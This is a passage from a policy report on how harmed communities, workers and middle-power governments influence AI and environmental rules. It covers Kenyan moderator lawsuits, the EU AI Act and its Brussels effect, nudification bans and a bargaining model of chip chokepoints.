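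The judges gave their unanimous opinion on 23 July 2025. They treated 1.5°C as the main temperature goal states had agreed on, and found that states' climate plans must be ambitious enough to contribute adequately to meeting it. They also found that customary international law, which applies even to countries outside the climate treaties, requires states to prevent serious harm to the climate. A state that fails to do so may have to compensate those it has injured, if they can show a sufficiently direct link between its conduct and the damage.

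The opinion partly reopened the question of liability, on which the islands had lost in Paris. The Paris decision kept the article on loss and damage from creating liability, but the judges based their finding on general international law. An advisory opinion isn't binding, and it is difficult to prove that one country's emissions caused a particular loss. So far the opinion's main use has been in argument. AOSIS cited it when asking for the 2025 climate talks to include an agenda item on the gap between national pledges and the 1.5°C limit. The alliance used it again in *Countries Cannot Walk Away From 1.5C* (2026), after the UN's environment agency reported that the world was likely to overshoot the limit.

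A country could try the same route for AI, because the General Assembly may ask the Court about any legal question. But the judges would have far less to draw on than they did for climate change, where they had several treaties and decades of agreed science.

### Inuit evidence and the Stockholm Convention

Inuit live in Canada, Greenland, Alaska and Russia and have no state of their own. In the 1980s and 1990s they learned that their food contained chemicals that few people in the Arctic had ever used. These persistent organic pollutants, which include the pesticide DDT and industrial chemicals called PCBs, last for years, travel north on air currents and build up in the fat of the seals and whales that Inuit eat. In the late 1980s, Canadian researchers found about five times as much PCB in the breast milk of Inuit women in northern Quebec as in that of women in the south of the province.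 The researchers had expected the northern women to serve as an uncontaminated comparison group.

*Indigenous Peoples in International Environmental Cooperation* describes how Arctic Indigenous groups influenced international environmental rules by lobbying national governments, taking part in scientific assessments and making their case directly at international meetings. The scientific work mattered because it supported a local complaint with measurements that governments had helped to produce.

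Representatives of the Inuit Circumpolar Conference could speak but not vote at the talks on a global treaty. In 1999 they gave the UN's environment agency a carving of an Inuit mother and child, which organisers still often display at the treaty's meetings, according to IISD (2021), a research institute that reports on environmental negotiations. Some tropical countries needed DDT to fight malaria, and Sheila Watt-Cloutier, who led the Conference's Canadian branch, told negotiators that Inuit did not want protection if it meant deaths elsewhere. This made it harder to dismiss their case as a rich-country demand. The treaty allows DDT for disease control.

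The Stockholm Convention, signed in May 2001 and in force since 2004, initially covered twelve chemicals or groups of chemicals. Its preamble acknowledges the particular risk to Arctic ecosystems and Indigenous communities. The 2013 Minamata Convention on mercury has similar wording, and the Inuit Circumpolar Council has asked for such wording in a treaty on plastics.

In *ICC Activities*, the organisation describes its own role in the talks as central. That is plausible for the preamble and the attention the Arctic received, but less clear for the bans, because many industrialised countries had already banned or restricted most of the twelve substances and so gave up little by signing. The treaty also couldn't remove pollutants already in the environment, and UNEP, the UN environment agency, reports that people in the Arctic still feel their effects. Watt-Cloutier nonetheless considers the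 convention a tremendous victory.

### Moderators and data workers in Kenya

AI companies pay people to label the images, text and audio they use to train models. Social media companies pay moderators to find and remove violent or abusive posts. Contractors in Kenya do a lot of this work for American firms, and the contractors' employees have brought the best-documented cases over it.

Daniel Motaung, a South African who moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi for a contractor called Sama, sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, in 2022. He says Sama fired him for trying to form a union. About 185 other moderators sued in 2023 after losing their jobs. They say they watched killings and child abuse for hours at a time with too little counselling, and they want $1.6 billion in compensation, according to the Associated Press's *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026).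 A psychiatrist at a Nairobi hospital diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 of them. Sama says it offered unlimited mental health support and four times the local minimum wage.

Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it because it had no operations in Kenya and did not employ the moderators. TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions* reported that the Court of Appeal let the cases go ahead in September 2024. But the court refused to make the companies pay the moderators' salaries in the meantime, so delay has been expensive for the moderators.

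The case has been long delayed. In February 2026 the labour court postponed its rulings again, and one moderator complained that the case was making it hard to find work and support a family, according to allAfrica's *Kenya: Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry From Petitioners* (2026). In April the court ordered a Meta executive to appear for cross-examination. The order settled only a point of procedure, though allAfrica reported it as a ruling in the moderators' favour. The case returns to court on 19 October 2026, still without findings on the main allegations, according to Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court*.

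People outside Kenya have also used its courts. Two Ethiopians and a Kenyan institute accuse Meta of amplifying hatred during the war in Tigray, when a mob murdered one of the Ethiopians' fathers after Facebook posts had named him. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, explains that the judges accepted the case because Sama was reviewing Facebook posts in Nairobi when the petition was filed in December 2022. Sama stopped that work three months later, so the court might have rejected the case if the petitioners had waited.

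### What Kenya and the ILO have offered

Kenya's draft AI policy would set standards for mental health support, written contracts and fair pay for people who label data or moderate content. ITWeb Africa's *Kenya sets standards for AI workers* reports that the policy would apply to foreign companies that use local contractors. But ITEdgeNews points out that it creates no binding obligations.

A separate business bill has passed Kenya's Senate. The Oversight Lab, a digital rights group that supports the workers, says the bill would give technology companies immunity. Kipruto reports in *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections* that workers on digital platforms want the government to change three clauses they believe favour foreign investors. If the Oversight Lab is right, parliament could take away much of what the moderators won in court.

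The workers also had an international opportunity. On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, adopted Convention 193 on platform work by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. The US and New Zealand voted against it. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) says the convention covers online data labelling and content moderation as well as delivery and taxi work. The convention gives workers a right to safe conditions, and to an explanation and human review when an automated system suspends them or withholds their pay.

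Data workers tried to influence the text of the ILO's convention on platform work. Unions and associations of Kenyan moderators and data labellers publicly called for a convention (The Standard, 2026), and data workers and moderators were among those who went to Geneva, according to the investors' group ICCR (2026). In *Data Work in the ILO Platform Labor Convention*, Salim Wagner, Miceli and colleagues (2026) asked for explicit protection of mental health, limits on non-disclosure agreements, and pay for time spent on training and waiting. But drivers and couriers far outnumber data workers, and the ILO would probably have adopted a convention without the data workers' efforts.

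The convention may also do little for people like the Nairobi moderators. It applies to digital labour platforms, which it defines broadly as companies that organise or facilitate paid work on request, according to The National Law Review's *ILO Adopts First Global Labor Standard for Platform Work* (2026). It is unclear whether that includes a contractor whose staff work in an office. Mondaq's *ILO Adopts Global Standard On Platform Work* (2026) reports that employers also avoided a rule, which some had expected, presuming that platform workers are employees. The convention takes effect only after two countries ratify it, and it binds only the countries that have ratified it.

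### Refusing to work or hand over data

Data workers have little power to refuse, because companies can replace them. The Oversight Lab says that Remotasks, a data-labelling platform, disabled Kenyan accounts without notice and left many people without wages they had earned.

Engineers at AI companies are much harder to replace. In 2018, Google employees pressed the company to leave Project Maven, a US military project that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let its contract expire. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) argues that such workers could influence how AI companies behave abroad, but also cites signs that their resistance to military work has weakened. Engineers usually aren't the people harmed, so communities that depend on them need their sympathy.

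Hollywood writers had both a grievance and bargaining power. They went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract that bars studios from counting AI-generated text as a writer's source material or forcing writers to use AI. The contract protects only union members working for those studios.

Refusing to share data works best before the data is public. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected hundreds of hours of Māori speech and refused to sell the recordings to a company that wanted them. It built its own speech recognition tools instead. But OpenAI later trained its Whisper model on more than 1,300 hours of Māori speech from the internet, without needing the broadcaster's recordings.

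### Authors and the price of pirated books

Most writers and artists never had a chance to refuse, because AI companies had already copied their work. Many have sued for copyright infringement. The largest payment so far came from a case that three authors brought against Anthropic in California in 2024.

In June 2025 the judge ruled that training a model on books was fair use, which requires no permission under American law, but that downloading millions of pirated copies to keep in a library was not. Damages for so many books could have been very large. Anthropic settled that September for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books.

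The settlement paid a large sum to people whose work the company had used, but it compensated them for piracy, not for training. If other courts agree that training on purchased books is legal, a company could still buy a copy of every book and train on them without paying royalties. The settlement also sets no precedent, and it covered only books registered with the US Copyright Office, which excluded many by foreign authors.

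The argument has spread to other countries, with mixed results. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled that OpenAI had infringed the rights of German songwriters because its models had memorised their lyrics. The same month, the photo agency Getty Images lost most of its case against Stability AI in London. Getty had dropped its main complaint about training because it could not show that it had taken place in Britain.

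### Residents and data centres

Data centres need land, electricity and often a lot of water, so local people can sometimes block them through planning rules. In Cerrillos, a district of Santiago in Chile, residents discovered in 2019 that Google planned a data centre that could use 169 litres of water a second in an area suffering from drought. In a local vote, more residents opposed the project than supported it, but the vote had no legal force, and the project got its environmental permit in 2020.

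The residents had more success in court. In February 2024 an environmental court partly reversed the permit because the assessment had not considered how climate change would affect the local aquifer. That September, Google said it would restart the application with a design cooled by air instead of water.

Similar protests have taken place in many countries, though usually as separate local disputes. In Uruguay, Google also switched a planned data centre to air cooling after protests during a severe drought in 2023. In the United States, the monitoring group Data Center Watch counted $98 billion of projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed in about three months of 2025, although delayed projects made up most of that total. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) notes that the African Union's 2024 AI strategy lists data centres' threat to water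 supplies among its environmental risks.

These residents have influenced where companies build and how they cool their machines, but haven't gained any say over which models the companies train there.

### Sexual deepfakes and the EU ban

Nudification apps turn an ordinary photo into a realistic fake nude. 444's *Mától tilos a meztelenítő AI-appok használata* (2026) cites research on 181 websites offering this, which together averaged more than 40 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. The targets are overwhelmingly women and girls.

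An amendment to the AI Act banned these tools in the EU from 2 December 2026. The ban also covers general image generators that repeatedly produce such pictures without reasonable safeguards. According to Cnews.cz's *EU tvrdě zaklekla na svlékací aplikace* (2026), the person shown must have agreed explicitly to this specific use, so general permission to use a photo is not enough. Companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

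Victims and their families had made the harm public well before the ban. In 2023, mothers in the Spanish town of Almendralejo spoke out after boys circulated fake nudes of more than 20 local girls, and the story spread across Europe. In November 2025 the European Parliament called for action against nudification apps in a resolution on protecting children online.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimates that the chatbot Grok produced about three million sexualised images on the social network X between 29 December 2025 and 8 January 2026. The images caused a scandal, and X announced restrictions in January. In March, the Parliament added a ban to its position on the amendment.

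The Grok scandal probably explains much of the ban's timing. The November resolution shows that the issue was on the agenda before the scandal, but the EU had passed the original AI Act in 2024, months after the Almendralejo case, without banning these tools. It also helped that lawmakers were already amending the Act, so they could add a ban without starting a new law.

Sergey Lagodinsky, one of the MEPs behind the ban, gives a further reason in Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). He thought the European Commission lacked the means, and perhaps the determination, to deal with the problem by reprimanding platforms, so he wanted to ban the technology itself. The victims also included politicians, and few groups harmed by AI have so many members who can write laws. A German think tank linked fifty European parliamentarians to pornographic deepfakes, and the Italian prime minister, Giorgia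 Meloni, had sought damages in court over fake pornography.

Victims' testimony probably made the ban politically possible, but there is little evidence that any one victims' campaign produced it. The connection is clearer in the US. After classmates made fake nudes of Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager, her family spent months trying to get Snapchat to remove them. Senator Ted Cruz took up her case and introduced the Take It Down Act, which makes publishing such images a crime and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Berry and Francesca Mani, a New Jersey teenager with a similar experience, campaigned for the bill, which became law in May 2025.

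Geo News' *UK banning deepfake AI nudification apps that have 'no reason to exist'* reports that the UK announced its own ban on nudification tools in December 2025, after calls from child-protection advocates, including the Children's Commissioner for England. The issue has gone further than the other three AI cases, perhaps because few governments want to defend these apps and no large industry depends on them.

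Critics doubt that the EU ban will help victims as much as its supporters hope. It applies only if the people in the images are identifiable, which the digital rights advocate Belén Luna Sanz thinks makes protection harder to get. Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* (2026) also reports concern that many national authorities lack the legal powers to enforce the ban.

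### Who is consulted and who decides

Officials can listen to harmed people without giving them any control over the result. Most of the groups above had a right to speak, but few had a vote that counted toward the decision.

| Decision | What affected people could do | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Stockholm Convention, 2001 | Inuit representatives could attend and speak | Governments |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Island governments could withhold their consent | Governments, by consensus |
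| Cerrillos permit, 2020 | Residents could hold a non-binding vote and later go to court | Chilean officials, then judges |
| ILO Convention 193, 2026 | Workers' delegates could vote | Governments, employers and workers |
| EU nudification ban, 2026 | Victims could lobby, and can now complain or sue | European Parliament and EU governments |

The ILO comes closest to sharing power with those affected. Each country sends four delegates, and each votes separately. Two represent the government, one represents employers and one represents workers. But the worker delegates usually come from national union federations and may know little about data labelling.

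Kenya's proposed AI law would set up an advisory committee of officials, businesses and civil society with no guaranteed place for trade unions, according to The Standard's *Kenya's AI Bill Must Put Workers at the Centre*. Even if unions got a seat, they could only give advice.

Harmed people can use the courts to make a company respond and can sometimes get a binding order, though they don't decide the outcome. This helps explain why the Cerrillos residents achieved more with a lawsuit than with a vote. But lawsuits take money and patience, and the Nairobi moderators are running out of both.

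### Does the harm just move elsewhere?

A common objection, which the Kenyan cases partly support, is that local victories only shift the harm to people with less protection. After the first lawsuit, Meta moved its African moderation work from Sama to another contractor, Majorel, and moderators allege that Majorel refused to hire people who had worked for Sama. Some of the work went to Ghana, where moderators have since described similar trauma and low pay.

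In April 2026, Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi after Meta ended another contract. HapaKenya's *The Oversight Lab blasts Meta & Sama following 1,108 layoffs in Kenya* (2026) reports that most of them trained AI systems. The lawsuits may have had little to do with the layoffs, which came four years after Motaung's case and affected a different kind of work, but critics could still present the layoffs as a result of suing a large client. The Oversight Lab draws the opposite lesson, that outsourcing contracts were never a secure basis for Kenya's place in the AI industry. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that in November the Lab called for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing.

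Data centres can move too, sometimes only a short distance. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of a large planned data centre called Project Blue, which would have given it access to city water. The developer went ahead with plans for the same site outside the city limits, using air cooling. Residents didn't stop the project, but they reduced its demand for water. Air cooling usually needs more electricity, so some of the harm may have shifted to the power grid and to people living near power stations.

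Other evidence suggests that protection spreads. Google adopted air cooling in both Chile and Uruguay instead of looking for a town that would accept the original design. After Meta's moderation work moved to Ghana, lawyers who had worked on the Kenyan cases began preparing claims for moderators there, so Meta faced legal problems in Ghana too. The Stockholm Convention went further by restricting the chemicals wherever people made or used them, and its members have since added many more to the list.

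Rules that apply where a product is sold are also harder to escape than rules that apply where it is made. A nudification company can move its servers out of the EU, but the ban still covers what it offers to people in the EU. On the ban's first day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they were keeping such apps off their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). If app stores and search engines remove the tools, fewer Europeans will find them, wherever the developers are based. People outside Europe will benefit only if the companies remove the tools there too.

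## Using market access to set rules

Any government can make compliance with its rules a condition of sale, as the EU has done with its ban on nudification apps. Even a government with no AI companies of its own has leverage if foreign companies want to keep its customers. A state that could never get the US or China to sign a treaty may still be able to bind American and Chinese companies this way.

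The EU's AI Act applies this principle to AI in general. As *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains, the Act covers companies that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever the companies are headquartered. It also covers systems whose output people use in the EU.

### Bradford's conditions for the Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's ability to set rules that companies follow worldwide, without any international agreement. Bradford's theory has five conditions:

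- Market size: the jurisdiction has so many well-off consumers that companies can't afford to leave.
- Regulatory capacity: its officials have the expertise to write detailed rules and the power to punish companies that break them.
- Strict rules: it chooses higher standards than other large markets do.
- Inelastic targets: the rules apply to something that can't easily move away. Consumers mostly stay where they are, while capital can leave.
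- Non-divisibility: for legal, technical or economic reasons, companies find it easier to follow one standard everywhere than to follow several.

In an interview with the Revue Européenne du Droit, Bradford said that other jurisdictions could in principle have the same effect, but that only the EU met all the conditions at the time. Besides having a big market, a state has to decide to build the institutions.

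The effect has two forms. In the "de facto" form, companies also change the products they sell outside the EU. In the "de jure" form, other governments copy the law. The first can lead to the second, because a company that already complies everywhere has a reason to want its competitors at home to face the same costs. If a company changes its product worldwide, Brazilians get the safer version, but Brazilian regulators can't stop the company from changing it back unless Brazil has a similar law.

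### When a company changes its product everywhere

Suppose a company earns 100 in a region that then introduces a new rule. The company can change its product worldwide at a cost of 20, build a separate regional version at a cost of 35, or leave the region. It keeps 80 if it makes the worldwide change, 65 if it builds the regional version and nothing if it leaves, so it changes the product everywhere.

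If the global change costs 60 instead, the regional version is the better choice. If the region is also worth only 30, both options lose money, so the company leaves.

| Regional revenue | Cost of global change | Left after global change | Left after regional version (cost 35) | Company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 80 | 65 | Change the product everywhere |
| 100 | 60 | 40 | 65 | Build a regional version |
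| 30 | 60 | −30 | −5 | Leave |
| 30 | 20 | 10 | −5 | Change the product everywhere |

The last row shows that even a small market can cause a global change if the change is cheap enough. The size of the market determines whether the company stays, but people elsewhere get the new product if changing it everywhere costs less than making a separate version for that market. The cost of a global change also includes any sales the company loses in other countries because the product has become slower, more expensive or less useful.

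Real companies have more options than these. They can launch late, or break the rule and hope the regulator doesn't act.

### What the AI Act requires of general-purpose models

General-purpose models can perform many tasks, and other companies can build products on them. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), everyone who provides such a model in the EU must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks, loss of control and help with making biological weapons. The AI Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, though the provider can argue that its model is an exception.

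These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, test models and order changes. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market and fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

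A voluntary code of practice details how providers can comply with the AI Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign but still has to obey the Act.

The AI Office used its powers for the first time on 29 August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it asked developers of some of the most advanced models about their security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. It also wrote to more than 30 companies that had neither published training summaries nor joined informal talks about compliance. Publishing a summary is one of the simplest requirements, and it had applied for a year.

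### Have companies complied worldwide?

Whether one market's rules change what companies do elsewhere depends largely on whether they can comply separately in each market. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes two opposing views on this. Christoph (2026) argues that AI is easier to divide by market than data protection was. To comply with the EU's data protection law (GDPR), companies had to rebuild how they stored and processed data, and then had little reason to keep a weaker system for other countries. An AI company, however, can sell the same model everywhere and give only its European customers the full risk assessments and disclosures.

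Iradukunda (2025) takes the opposite view, arguing that the EU's code becomes the worldwide minimum for companies that sign it. The code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and customising a model for each market is expensive.

Whether a region's AI rules affect people elsewhere depends on the duty they impose. A company can switch on labels for AI-generated images in one region only. Retraining a frontier model for each region would cost more, so a safeguard built in through training will probably reach everyone. People outside the EU can also read a published training summary.

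It is harder to show that the Act caused a global change. Several signatories already had safety frameworks before the code existed. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, also requires large frontier developers to publish such frameworks and report critical safety incidents, so American companies would need some of the same procedures even without the EU. The best evidence would be a company changing a model worldwide to meet a European requirement that neither the company nor its home government already wanted, but no clear public example has emerged.

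### Regional versions and delayed releases

The evidence that companies treat Europe differently is better. Google added AI-written answers to its American search results in May 2024 and planned to bring them to more than 100 countries, but Europeans still got ordinary lists of links. Apple and Meta also held back AI features in Europe. CEPA, an American think tank, reported that the companies said they were being cautious because of several European laws, while many European policymakers suspected them of trying to discredit the rules.

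GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and used public sources to judge why some reached the EU or UK late or not at all. The companies made 11% of releases available in the EU later than in the US, or not at all, and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

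GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases to regulation, mostly data protection law. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any of them. But the data end before the Commission could enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, so they can't show how companies will respond to the threat of fines.

The delays have also become less common. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies withheld no publicly released model from the EU or the UK, perhaps because regulators had clarified how data protection law applied. The longest Europeans waited for a top-ranked model was 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, but developers could build on the model from the start.

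American security policy may now be the bigger obstacle. Companies have offered some powerful models only to selected organisations, and the US export controls of June 2026 led Anthropic to suspend two models. The Brussels effect depends on companies wanting to sell in the EU and being free to do so, so the EU's consumers give it little leverage if the US government forbids the sale.

### Few governments have copied the Act

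Many countries modelled their data protection laws on the EU's, but fewer have copied its AI Act. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found two AI laws in Peru that resembled the Act, though analysts doubted that Peru could enforce them. It found similar drafts only in Canada and Brazil. Canada's bill has since died, as the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a think tank, notes. Brazil's was still in committee in July 2026.

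Schwab and colleagues also found demanding bills in Chile, Kenya and Nigeria, none of which had passed. One expert told them that the Chilean government's bill closely followed the AI Act, and that academics, companies and civil society had all opposed it at public hearings. The government that took office in March 2026 has not supported the bill's progress.

European rules may not suit poorer countries that copy them. Okolo and Raji cite critics who point to differences in social norms, economies and the capacity to enforce the law. A country can translate the EU's AI Act in a few months but may need years to train officials who can assess a frontier model. Some countries may not need to copy the Act. An expert reviewer for Schwab and colleagues attributed Switzerland's lack of AI rules to its reliance on the Act, which Swiss companies must follow if they sell to the EU.

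*Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) compares the Brussels effect with a more cooperative theory, which treats the AI Act as one approach among several that regulators can learn from. South Korea's AI law fits this theory better than the idea that it simply imitated the EU. Like the AI Act, it sets a threshold for training compute, but at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. Its strictest duties apply only to models that meet this threshold, are state of the art and pose severe risks.

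### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The EU amended the AI Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the Act's rules on high-risk AI were due to apply. These rules cover systems used in areas including hiring, education, policing and border control. They will now apply to most high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as toys and medical devices from 2 August 2028.

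According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the official reason for the delay was that technical standards and other support for companies were not ready. This is a real problem because the standards explain what a company has to do to meet the Act's broad requirements.

Other rules kept their original dates. Mondaq's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* explains that chatbots had to identify themselves as AI from 2 August, though existing image and text generators got four more months to add machine-readable marks to their output. The amendment did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models either, but it removed the Commission's power to extend a code of practice to companies that hadn't signed it. This weakens the EU's position towards Meta, one of those companies.

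CEPA's *The Washington Effect* suggested in 2025 that American deregulation was drawing the EU towards a pause, at a time when the new Commission already wanted to make Europe more competitive. European companies, including AI labs, had also lobbied for a delay. The final dates suggest that American pressure was not the main cause. The EU gave more time to the many European businesses that use high-risk systems, but left in place the rules for general-purpose models, which fall mostly on American companies.

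The delay could weaken the Brussels effect. Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) argues that announcing strict rules and then postponing them damages the EU's credibility without giving it the capital or scale to compete with the US and China. Companies that expect another delay have good reason to put off spending on compliance, and foreign governments have less reason to copy the law.

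### Rules in twenty middle-power jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues examined what governments outside the US and China had required of general-purpose AI. They covered the EU and 19 countries and territories from nine world regions. None was home to a company that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. France and Canada qualified because their leading labs, Mistral and Cohere, had not crossed that threshold, according to outside estimates.

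Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched laws, regulations, official guidance, strategies and bills for provisions on assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They used an AI model to find and classify many of the provisions, checked each one against the original text, and asked outside experts to review the results for each jurisdiction. They also recorded when a completed search found nothing, to distinguish these cases from searches that had not been done.

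The researchers found 382 relevant provisions in 101 documents, but only 85 provisions (22%) were legally binding. The EU had 26 of these and Brazil had 18. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions had no binding provision of their own:

| Binding rules in force on general-purpose AI | Jurisdictions |
|---|---|
| Duties on model developers across the economy | EU, South Korea |
| Other binding rules | Australia, Brazil, Canada, India, Peru, Singapore, Taiwan, UK |
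| None of their own | Chile, France, Germany, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Switzerland, UAE |

EU law applies directly in France and Germany, so eight jurisdictions have no national or EU-wide binding rules. The UAE's only binding provisions come from a financial zone in Dubai, and the total of ten apparently leaves those provisions out.

The middle group mostly regulates how people use AI. Brazil's binding rules include ones for its courts and election campaigns. The UK's binding rules are in laws on online safety and crime, and none imposes duties on model developers. The study's abstract states that only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models, but the detailed findings also include a South Korean provision.

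Governments have been quicker to set up testing bodies than to give them powers. Eleven jurisdictions have an institution that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can force a company to act on the results. The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models that companies choose to submit, but it can't order a company to fix a dangerous flaw.

The study's definitions draw partly on the AI Act, which makes the EU's rules look more complete, and it leaves out military AI and court rulings. It also covers what documents require, which can differ from what happens in practice. For example, a Japanese expert said that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", even when it isn't law. In Chile, a consumer agency's recommendation led commercial websites to identify their chatbots as AI, despite initial resistance from industry.

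The AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues that middle powers should stop trying to constrain frontier developers and instead govern how people use AI. Most of these governments already regulate use. This lets them work through banks, hospitals and online platforms they already supervise, but it gives them little control over what a model can do when it reaches their countries.

### Could smaller markets combine?

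Small markets could give companies more reason to stay by adopting common rules. Suppose a company can earn 30 in revenue from each of two regions, but their rules require different versions of its product, and each version costs 35. The company leaves both. If the regions adopt the same rule, one version can serve both, and the company earns 60 in revenue for a cost of 35.

Governments would first have to agree on which models the rule covers. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations currently faces extra duties in the EU but not in South Korea. The two could settle that difference by agreeing on a number, but fifteen of the seventeen jurisdictions that define general-purpose AI or a type of it rely on written descriptions of the model or its output, which are harder to align. Most testing provisions also specify a test but not what counts as passing. Little of this is binding law, so governments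 could still agree on common definitions and tests before they legislate.

Governments may find it easiest to start with their own purchasing. Japan's 2026 guideline requires companies that sell generative AI to the government to provide evidence of testing. If several governments asked for the same evidence, a company could prepare it once and submit it to all of them. Such requirements would affect only companies that want government contracts, but most large developers probably do.

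Smaller states could also use the EU's powers. Iradukunda suggests that they record serious incidents using the categories in the EU's code and share the records with the AI Office, which can order a company to fix a model or withdraw it from the EU market. But the better-resourced partner in such an arrangement tends to set the agenda.

CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) recommends that the EU and middle powers build a shared alternative to the American and Chinese approaches. It would combine regulation with competition law to spread power among more companies. Amazon and Microsoft supported the project, though tougher competition enforcement would not be in their interest.

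Keeping such a group together would be difficult. A member that relaxed its rules might get new models earlier or attract investment. The EU can take its members to court for failing to apply its laws, but a looser coalition would have to rely on trust. The US could also offer individual members a better deal, as it did when developing countries united over patents on medicines.

### Trade pressure on digital rules

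The worked example assumes that the government keeps its rule. The US can make this expensive by threatening tariffs on the country's unrelated exports. A rule that costs an American AI company a few million dollars could then cost that country's car industry billions, and car makers would join the opposition to it.

Canada's experience with a digital services tax shows how quickly trade pressure can work. In June 2025, Donald Trump broke off trade talks over the tax, which would have fallen mainly on large American technology companies. Canada dropped it two days later, just before the first payments were due. The United States could make the same threat over an AI rule.

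The EU has resisted US pressure for longer. When it announced an €890 million fine against Google under its Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large online platforms, Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price", according to Soares. AI companies could appeal to Washington in the same way if the Commission fined them under the AI Act.

Industry groups also ask the US government to act against other countries' rules. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives cites a mapping of submissions to US trade negotiators, which found 260 complaints by 10 technology lobby groups about rules in more than 40 countries. The groups complained most about restrictions on moving data across borders, followed by digital services taxes and rules on cloud services. Canada, the EU and Brazil were among the main targets.

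These figures show what the companies want, but not how often they get it, since a complaint doesn't oblige the US government to act. Some of the complaints may be reasonable. For example, a requirement to store data locally can protect privacy, but also shield local companies from competition. The Centre, which favours stronger regulation, sees the complaints as an effort to remove rules one country at a time. It argues that middle powers should respond by writing protections for workers, data and the environment into their trade agreements with each other.

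The immediate question for the AI Act is whether the Commission will impose penalties while the US is threatening retaliation. Before enforcement began, researchers and campaign groups urged the Commission to use its powers early. One of them, Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. A Commission official said the AI Office intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with the companies.

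## Withholding what the major powers need

The US can use tariffs against other countries' AI rules because those countries need its market. But the US also needs things from those countries, including the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. A supply, service or location that others need and can't quickly replace is called a chokepoint. A country that has one can threaten to withhold it or ask for something in return for continued access.

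Refusing to sell costs the supplier income, so most governments would rather threaten to refuse than do it. How much they can gain from the threat depends on how well each side would manage without a deal.

### A simple bargaining model

The mathematician John Nash proposed a solution to this kind of problem in 1950. Each side has an outside option, which is what it would get if the talks failed. Nash's solution is the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their outside options. When they are dividing a fixed amount, this deal gives each side the same gain.

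Suppose a supply deal is worth 100 in total to a major power and its supplier. Without it, the major power would get 60 by using older products or another source, and the supplier would get 10 by selling elsewhere. That adds up to 70, so the deal creates a gain of 30. If they split this gain equally, each gets 15 more than it would without the deal, which leaves the supplier with 25 and the major power with 75.

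| Situation | Major power's outside option | Supplier's outside option | Gain from a deal | Supplier gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 10 | 30 | 25 |
| Major power finds a substitute | 80 | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Major power threatens retaliation | 60 | −10 | 50 | 15 |
| Both of these | 80 | −10 | 30 | 5 |
| Supplier finds another buyer | 60 | 30 | 10 | 35 |

The supplier's share is (100 + its outside option − the major power's outside option) ÷ 2. That share therefore falls by 10 whether a substitute improves the major power's outside option by 20 or retaliation worsens the supplier's by 20.

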